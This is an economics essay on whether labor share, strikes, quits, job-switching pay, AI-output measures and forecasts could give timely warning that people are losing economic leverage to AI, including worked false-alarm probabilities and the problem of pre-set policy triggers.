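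The share can also hold steady while most people lose influence as customers. If spending out of wages fell from $50 to $40 and spending out of dividends rose from $18 to $28, total consumption would still be $68, but producers would have reason to make fewer family cars and more yachts. US figures for household consumption even include hospital care that government programs pay for. Spending by people who live on wages would be a better measure of ordinary customers' leverage, but it would largely duplicate wage statistics.

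### Strikes and unions

A strike directly tests whether an employer can manage without its workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major Work Stoppages in 2025* (2026) counts 30 stoppages with at least 1,000 workers each, involving 306,800 people in all. The Economic Policy Institute's *A growing number of workers went on strike in 2025* (2026) reports that 1.8 million people took part in major stoppages in 1974.

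Three quarters of the workers in the 2025 stoppages worked in state or local government. Only 74,000 worked in private industry, about one in 1,700 private employees. These private workers stayed out for an average of 10.6 working days, compared with 3.1 for the government workers. Strikes became less common outside health care, but the researcher Johnnie Kallas told Becker's that the number in health care rose 58.3 percent in 2025 (*In a cooling strike climate, healthcare heated up*). Most nursing still requires someone at the bedside, so these strikes provide little evidence about the leverage of office workers whom AI could replace.

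The official count leaves out most stoppages because they are too small. A tracker based at Cornell University found 303 stoppages in 2025. A low count is also ambiguous, since employers may have given in to the threat of a strike, or workers may have decided not to strike because they knew they would lose. In some cases US employers can legally hire permanent replacements for strikers, and AI could make the threat of replacement credible in jobs where a company would once have struggled to find enough people.

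Union membership is steadier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) reports that 10.0 percent of employees were members in 2025, down from 20.1 percent in 1983. In the private sector the rate was 5.9 percent, the same as a year earlier. But it was only 0.8 percent in finance, 1.2 percent in insurance and 1.3 percent in professional and technical services, which are among the industries most exposed to AI. Membership in these industries can hardly fall further, so it can't provide a warning. Workers there bargain mostly on their own, by threatening to leave.

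### Quitting and changing jobs

An insurance claims adjuster who earns $60,000 and has a $66,000 offer from a rival insurer can take the job or ask her employer to match the offer. If AI then leads the rival to stop hiring adjusters, she loses that choice even though her pay, her hours and her company's labor share haven't changed. If this happened to many adjusters, fewer would quit, so a drop in resignations could reveal the loss before wages did.

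Americans quit 3.365 million jobs in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *September JOLTS Data Show Quits Up 321,000 and Hires Up 131,000* (2026). That is about 2.1 percent of all jobs, compared with about 3 percent at the peak in early 2022 and 1.3 percent in the slump of 2009. Quits can change sharply from month to month, as they did when they rose 10.5 percent from August to September, so a single month's figure is weak evidence of a trend.

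The pay gain from changing jobs measures how much better workers' outside offers are. In the Atlanta Fed's data, people who changed jobs in the summer of 2022 typically earned about 8 percent more than a year earlier, while those who stayed earned about 6 percent more. By early 2025 the gap had almost disappeared. This measure is imperfect because people choose whether to move. When offers are poor, those who still change jobs may be the few with good offers, along with people who lost their old jobs and accepted whatever job they could find.

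All these measures move with the business cycle because leverage does too. In a recession, employers need fewer workers and have more applicants, so quitting or striking becomes riskier. In 2009, only 12,500 people took part in major stoppages, the fewest since at least 1973. But the labor share reached local peaks in the recessions of 2008 and 2020, as the economist Alex Tabarrok points out in Marginal Revolution's *The Labor Share Fell. So What?* (2026), because total income fell by more than pay. Phillips calls the labor share a barometer of who has the upper hand, but in those years it would have suggested that workers had it just when they were least able to quit or strike.

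Separating the effects of AI from those of the business cycle requires comparing occupations or industries. The share of US jobs that were vacant fell from 7.5 percent in March 2022 to 4 percent in December 2025, then rose to 4.6 percent in October 2026. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that finance and professional services led October's openings. Those industries would probably not be leading a recovery in vacancies if AI had already removed much of their need for people, though one month is weak evidence.

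### Have owners gained what workers lost?

Some economists responded to 2026's headlines about a record-low labor share by arguing that owners had gained less than the figures implied. *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long 2026), written for the think tank ITIF, compares the growth of different types of income between early 2015 and early 2026. Wages and salaries grew 68 percent, while dividends and interest together grew only 52 percent. Rental income grew 92 percent, and taxes on production and imports, including tariffs, grew 87 percent. Much of the rental income is rent that homeowners are assumed to pay themselves. Long is right that income that doesn't go to workers doesn't necessarily go to shareholders.

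But after-tax profits grew 113 percent. Long sets most of that growth aside because it came from profits that companies kept, which grew 168 percent. Shareholders own those profits too, and usually benefit through a higher share price. The national accounts also count money spent on share buybacks as kept by companies, although it goes to shareholders. Long's argument about income therefore fails for the largest part of the gain. It is even less reassuring about leverage, because companies with plenty of their own profit to invest need other people's savings less.

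In the Tax Foundation article *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income*, DiSalvo and York make a stronger case. They leave out depreciation and taxes on production and profits, which nobody receives as personal income, and divide up the rest.

| Share of remaining income | Late 1940s | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay | about 69% | 68.3% |
| Income of sole owners and partners | about 18% | 9.1% |
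| Profits, interest and rent | about 13% | 22.6% |

This shows convincingly that capital doesn't receive half of all income. DiSalvo and York also conclude that labor's share made a "round trip", rising to about 75 percent in the 1970s and then returning to its old level. That is true of employees' pay, but many owners in the 1940s were farmers living off their own work, and DiSalvo and York think owners' income is mostly pay for work. If all of it is counted that way, labor's share fell from about 87 to 77 percent. The largest jump in capital's share came in 2020 and 2021, too early for generative AI to have caused it.

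Tabarrok accepts that the labor share has fallen but denies that this must mean a transfer from workers to owners. Total pay, adjusted for inflation, is higher than ever, and more productive capital could have raised both pay and profits. Wolfers estimates that a five-point fall in the share costs the average worker about $10,000 a year, assuming output would have been just as large without the fall. Workers would break even on a drop from 59 to 54 percent if its cause also raised output by about 9 percent. Automation might do that, but higher markups almost certainly wouldn't, so the dispute about income depends on what caused the fall, which is still unsettled. Wolfers's claims about who receives the capital income are better supported.

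Tabarrok's argument is little help in judging leverage, because a worker can become better paid and easier to replace at the same time. Wolfers describes how workers lose leverage when a boss can credibly threaten to move a factory abroad. They may give up a raise even if the factory never moves. AI could give employers the same threat against office workers. Wolfers also describes Hubmer and Restrepo's explanation for the fall in the labor share, in which large automated firms took customers from smaller ones but neither kind of firm became less generous to its staff. To the extent that this is right, the labor share fell without any employer using such a threat.

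Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, puts more weight on power. Before 2000, low unemployment usually helped workers claim a larger share of income, but recently their share has fallen despite low unemployment. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, Bernstein (2026) takes this as a sign that workers' weaker bargaining power, capital's political power and the tax code now favor owners. He quotes Greg Ip's figures that, after inflation, hourly wages have risen 3 percent since the end of 2019 and profits 50 percent. The shift in income is hard to dispute. It is also consistent with workers losing leverage, but part of the recent fall in their share came from prices rising before pay could catch up. Low unemployment also overstated employers' demand for workers, since vacancies had fallen by almost half from their peak and fewer workers were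 quitting. Bernstein's explanation would be more convincing if the labor share kept falling even after vacancies and quits had fully recovered.

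## Could these indicators give warning in time?

Existing statistics could give an early hint that people are losing economic leverage, but probably not a confident warning. Recessions, price swings and tax changes also affect these figures, so most alarms from a single indicator could well be false. Confirming an alarm could take about two years, and people might lose some of their ability to respond in the meantime. Researchers have proposed more direct measures of AI's role in the economy, but statistical offices don't collect most of the data needed for them.

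### Measuring what AI does in the economy

Kulveit and colleagues would measure AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labor and capital. They would also track how much money AI systems spend without human supervision and what fraction of major corporate decisions AI makes.

National accounts don't show AI's share of GDP because they sort income by who receives it, and an AI system receives none. When an insurer uses AI to settle claims, the income appears as pay and profit at the AI supplier, profit at the insurer, and data center rent. Statisticians would have to separate the part of each amount that is due to AI and then decide what its work is worth.

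If AI's work is measured by its price, AI's share of GDP could stay small long after people have lost most of the work. Suppose the insurer used to pay staff $20 to settle a claim and now pays $1 for AI to do it. With 100,000 claims a year, AI's work is worth $100,000 at the price of AI, or $2 million at replacement cost, which is what the staff would have been paid. If the price of AI halves, the first figure falls to $50,000, although AI settles as many claims as before. Anthropic's total sales, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, equal only about 0.2 percent of US GDP. Replacement cost is closer to what matters for leverage, but it is hard to estimate once nobody does the work by hand. It also exaggerates AI's role where a company uses AI for extra checks it would never have paid people to make.

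*AI Dark Output*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, uses "dark output" to mean value that AI creates but that GDP, prices and labor statistics miss or distort. Some of this value comes from work that AI has taken over from people. SemiAnalysis doubts that anyone can observe dark output directly, so it tracks job displacement instead. That is a reasonable substitute, but it brings back all the difficulties of deciding whether AI caused a job loss.

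Unsupervised spending is hard to define and to observe. A bank's records show whose account paid for something, but not whether a person chose it. If a manager gives an AI agent $50,000 a month for advertising and the agent buys 4,000 ads, the unsupervised spending could be $50,000 or nothing, depending on whether approving the budget counts as supervision. Major corporate decisions raise the same problem, because directors and managers usually sign them regardless of who or what worked them out. Statisticians would need companies' internal logs and a common rule for interpreting them.

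Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, point out that comparable worldwide data on tasks delegated to AI, on audit logs and on how often people override AI don't yet exist. They instead use figures for AI investment, AI adoption, industrial robots and data centers' electricity use. They report each figure separately because a single index could hide the differences between them.

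### Using AI and losing influence

The website *Tracking AI Influence* collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society, together with news about gradual disempowerment. But more influence for AI doesn't always mean less for people. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed metrics don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. Programmers who let AI write all their code may still decide what to build, and many people would call that progress. Kulveit and colleagues also list how to distinguish the two kinds of use as an open research question.

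The post suggests interviewing people who use AI about whether they feel disempowered, and checking how well they can predict what a system will do. It also suggests testing whether people who are supposed to oversee AI just approve whatever it recommends. Suppose a bank's loan officers accept 98 percent of an AI system's recommendations. They may be checking carefully and finding few mistakes, or they may not be checking at all. To find out, the bank could slip in 50 applications that are marked as recommended for approval but that any careful officer would refuse. If the officers catch 45, they are probably still exercising judgment, but if they catch 10, their approval is little evidence that a loan is sound.

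A reply to the post warns that such tests mostly find the kinds of failure their designers expect. The tests also miss institutional problems, such as staff who notice a mistake but keep quiet because they worry about liability.

Even a perfect test of oversight wouldn't measure economic leverage. An officer who catches all 50 bad applications has little leverage if the bank could easily hire someone else to do the same checks. And a nurse who blindly follows an AI system's advice may still be very hard to replace at the bedside.

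Other indices measure welfare or democracy. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) argues that an AI system can pass every check under the EU's AI Act and still contribute to job losses that shrink household purchasing power and the tax base. It proposes a welfare index to fill this gap in current AI rules. Like household income, though, such an index could stay high because of generous benefits, even as people lose economic leverage.

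International IDEA (2026), an intergovernmental organization that supports democracy, publishes indices for 174 countries based on 155 indicators. These indices could help show whether governments had begun to serve people less, but by then some of the harm that an early warning is meant to prevent would already have happened.

### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose an alarm sounds in 80 percent of periods when leverage is eroding and in 30 percent of other periods, and that erosion occurs in 10 percent of all periods. Out of 1,000 periods, 100 have erosion, and the alarm sounds in 80 of them. It also sounds in 270 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 350 alarms occur during erosion, so an alarm raises the probability of erosion from 10 percent to about 23 percent.

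If p is the probability of erosion before the alarm, h is how often the alarm sounds during erosion and f is how often it sounds in ordinary periods, the general formula is

probability of erosion after an alarm = hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

The indicators are more reliable when they give no alarm than when they give one. In this example, erosion is under way in 20 of the 650 periods without an alarm, or about 3 percent.

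A 23 percent probability can still justify an inexpensive response. If acting would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile on average when the loss is more than about 4.4 times the cost of acting. A weak alarm might therefore justify a new survey of employers, but not rewriting the whole tax system.

Nobody knows how often these indicators would detect a real loss of leverage or raise a false alarm. AI has not yet removed most people's leverage in any country, so we can't test detection. Past data give some idea of false alarms. An alarm set to go off whenever the US labor share fell by three points in five years would have gone off in the 2000s, long before generative AI. Some of that fall may have been a real loss of leverage from other causes, so whether the alarm was false depends on whether it was meant to detect any loss or only one caused by AI.

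### What a second indicator adds

A second indicator with the same error rates helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Both would give a warning in 64 of the 100 periods with erosion and in 81 of the 900 ordinary ones, so a warning from both raises the probability of erosion to 44 percent. A third would raise it to 68 percent. But requiring every indicator to give a warning misses more real cases. One indicator misses 20 of the 100, two miss 36 and three miss 49.

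Indicators are often wrong at the same time, because a recession or a jump in prices can affect several of them at once. The third row of the table assumes that after a false alarm from the first indicator, the second also sounds 60 percent of the time instead of 30. After a correct alarm from the first, the second sounds 85 percent of the time instead of 80.

| Alarms that sound | Periods with erosion, out of 100 | Ordinary periods, out of 900 | Probability of erosion |
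|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| Two with unrelated mistakes | 64 | 81 | 44% |
| Two with partly shared mistakes | 68 | 162 | 30% |
| Two that always sound together | 80 | 270 | 23% |

Chen uses the labor share and the gap between productivity and pay as signs that the economy is vulnerable to AI. These are almost the same indicator, because both depend on how pay grows relative to productivity, though the two series can use different prices and cover different workers. Chen also uses the velocity of money, or GDP divided by the money supply, which fell from 2.19 in 1997 to 1.41 in 2025. Velocity adds new information, but not necessarily about workers, because it can fall when the Federal Reserve buys bonds and the money supply grows.

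According to The Loop's *Recentring the demos in the measurement of democracy*, the main democracy datasets largely measure the same things, and those that rely on expert judgments may reflect the experts' biases. Adding a second democracy index to International IDEA's would therefore help less than adding data on hiring or taxes.

A better pair would be young people's hiring in exposed jobs and the cost of an accepted AI project. A recession can reduce hiring, but it doesn't make AI better at finishing freelance projects. If both indicators moved, a recession alone would be a less likely explanation.

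Adding indicators can lead to more false alarms if people respond to whichever one looks most alarming. If 20 unrelated indicators each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in an ordinary year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 64 percent. Anyone tracking several indicators should therefore decide beforehand which combinations count as a warning.

### What forecasters expect

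Forecasts give a way to judge whether a change is surprising. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists and several other groups between October 2025 and February 2026. They asked for an overall forecast and for separate forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. These are the economists' median forecasts:

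| | Labor share, 2030 | Labor share, 2050 | Participation, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 55.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 59.2% |
| Overall forecast | 54.3% | 50.0% | 61.0% | 58.3% |
| Rapid AI progress | 52.0% | 45.0% | about 59% | 55.0% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarizes a survey of economists and AI experts. The survey used 55.5 percent as the labor share for 2025, and the AI experts expected it to fall to 40 percent by 2050 if AI progress was rapid. Participation, the fraction of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent at the start of 2025. The summary notes that the Congressional Budget Office projects participation of about 62.2 percent in 2050, well above even the economists' forecast for slow AI progress.

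Forecasters on Metaculus, a public platform, expect the labor share to fall faster than the surveyed economists do. On December 5, 2026, the median forecast on its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* was that labor would receive 57.8 percent of US national income in 2030 and 55.7 percent in 2035, down from 62.1 percent when the hub launched. These levels are higher than those in the economists' survey partly because national income leaves out depreciation. The Metaculus forecast for 2030 is a proportional fall of 7 percent, compared with 2 percent in the economists' overall forecast and 6 percent in their rapid scenario.

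Only 37 people had forecast the 2030 share on Metaculus, and they were very uncertain. They gave a one-in-four chance that it would be below 53.4 percent and the same chance that it would be above 60.7 percent.

Their employment forecasts are less dramatic. The median forecast is that employment will fall 0.9 percent between 2025 and 2030 and 2.2 percent by 2035, with a one-in-four chance that it will fall more than 11 percent by 2035. In June, Metaculus showed falls of 0.8 and 2.0 percent, so six months of AI progress hardly changed the medians. If AI stopped improving on benchmarks, the forecasters would expect employment to grow 0.7 percent by 2035. They therefore seem to attribute a loss of about 3 percent of jobs to further progress, although different people answered the two questions.

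Better evidence about AI's abilities would not settle most of the disagreement. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI will improve. The economists gave rapid progress an average probability of 14 percent, but a quarter of them said 6.7 percent or less and another quarter said 20 percent or more. If two people used 6.7 and 20 percent as their starting probabilities of erosion, the alarm described above would raise them to 16 and 40 percent, so the two could agree about the data and still disagree about whether to act.

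### Fixing a threshold in advance

A threshold chosen beforehand makes it harder to explain away bad news or to panic over a bad quarter. Forecasts for different scenarios could provide one. For instance, the threshold for 2030 could be a labor share of 53.5 percent, halfway between the economists' forecasts for the slow and rapid scenarios.

The US labor share is already below that, at 53.0 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' series. But the survey's figure for 2025 is more than a point above the bureau's current estimates for late that year, so the two levels are not directly comparable. Using changes instead requires choosing a starting point. The latest reading is 2.6 points below this decade's average, which Fortune put at 55.6 percent in January, but only about 0.9 points below its level a year earlier. A two-point threshold would therefore have triggered a warning if the drop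 were measured from the decade's average, but not if it were measured from the year-earlier level.

The labor share also separates the scenarios poorly in the near term. Economists expect it to be 54.0 percent in 2030 after moderate AI progress, one point lower than after slow progress, and revisions alone can move it by half a point. Median household income would be misleading as an alarm, because economists expect it to be higher if AI progress is rapid. AI use separates the scenarios best. They expect people to use generative AI in 24 percent of work hours in 2030 if progress is rapid and in 8 percent if it is slow. But this kind of adoption figure can't show whether people are gaining or losing influence.

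Even a good threshold can fail when the economy changes. In 2019, the economist Claudia Sahm proposed a rule that signals a recession when the three-month average of the US unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The rule fitted past recessions very well. It signaled a recession in the summer of 2024, but the economy kept growing. The signal was wrong partly because unemployment had risen as more people looked for work, and layoffs were not the main cause. Analysts of AI have no comparable series of past cases for testing a rule.

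### When an indicator becomes a target

Indicators can lose their meaning once governments reward or punish people for changing them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. If a low labor share triggered a tax on AI companies, owners could relabel some of their profit as salary, much as American business owners relabeled salary as profit when that saved them tax. If regulators penalized unsupervised AI spending, companies could hire someone to approve every purchase without looking at it. Tests using planted errors would be harder to game, provided the people being tested couldn't recognize the errors as planted.

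Well-meant policies can have the same effect. Economists in the survey expected a federal job guarantee to raise participation by about 2 percentage points in 2030 if AI progress was rapid, which is about the difference between their forecasts for slow and rapid progress that year. A job guarantee could therefore help many people while hiding the fall in participation that was supposed to provide the warning. Counting guaranteed jobs separately would solve this particular problem.

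### Would people still be able to respond?

Suppose leverage starts to erode in January 2027 and the labor share immediately begins to fall. A cautious analyst waits for four quarters of decline, and the last of those figures comes out in February 2028. If she also waits for the autumn revisions, she can't confirm the decline until November 2028, nearly two years after it began. If Congress then takes a year to pass a law, the response begins almost three years after the erosion began. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation within five years, wages have collapsed by about then. With full automation in 20 years, the same delay would leave much more time to respond.

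Faster data would shorten only part of this delay. Monthly payroll records could show a fall in hiring within weeks, but analysts would still need time to rule out a recession as the cause. Democracy indices are slower. International IDEA published its 2025 data in June 2026, and governments may take years to change how they treat people they no longer need.

Governments may also wait for visible harm. Economists in the survey thought Congress was unlikely to adopt any of six proposed policies by the end of 2026, including the retraining program that 72 percent of them supported. Some reasoned that AI hadn't yet caused enough disruption for Congress to act. Several doubted that labor market policies could keep up with automation if AI progressed rapidly.

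Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would become less able to respond as the evidence got stronger, because workers would have less political influence and the companies that gain from automation would have more. Those companies also hold much of the data that would show what was happening. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, waiting for a second or third alarm would make responding harder, which the probabilities above don't take into account. But this is a prediction about politics, and nobody has yet measured how quickly a loss of economic leverage weakens people's ability to change the law.

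Governments could reduce the delay by agreeing on a response in advance. The United States already does this on a small scale, by giving unemployed people extra weeks of benefits when a state's unemployment passes set levels. A similar law could start payments to households, or a tax on AI profits, when several indicators crossed their thresholds. The law would need to allow for revisions to the data. Revisions to the labor share for the first quarter of 2026 would have caused a trigger set at 54 percent to start the payments in August and probably to call for their end in November. A later legislature could also repeal the law, perhaps under pressure from the companies that would have to pay.
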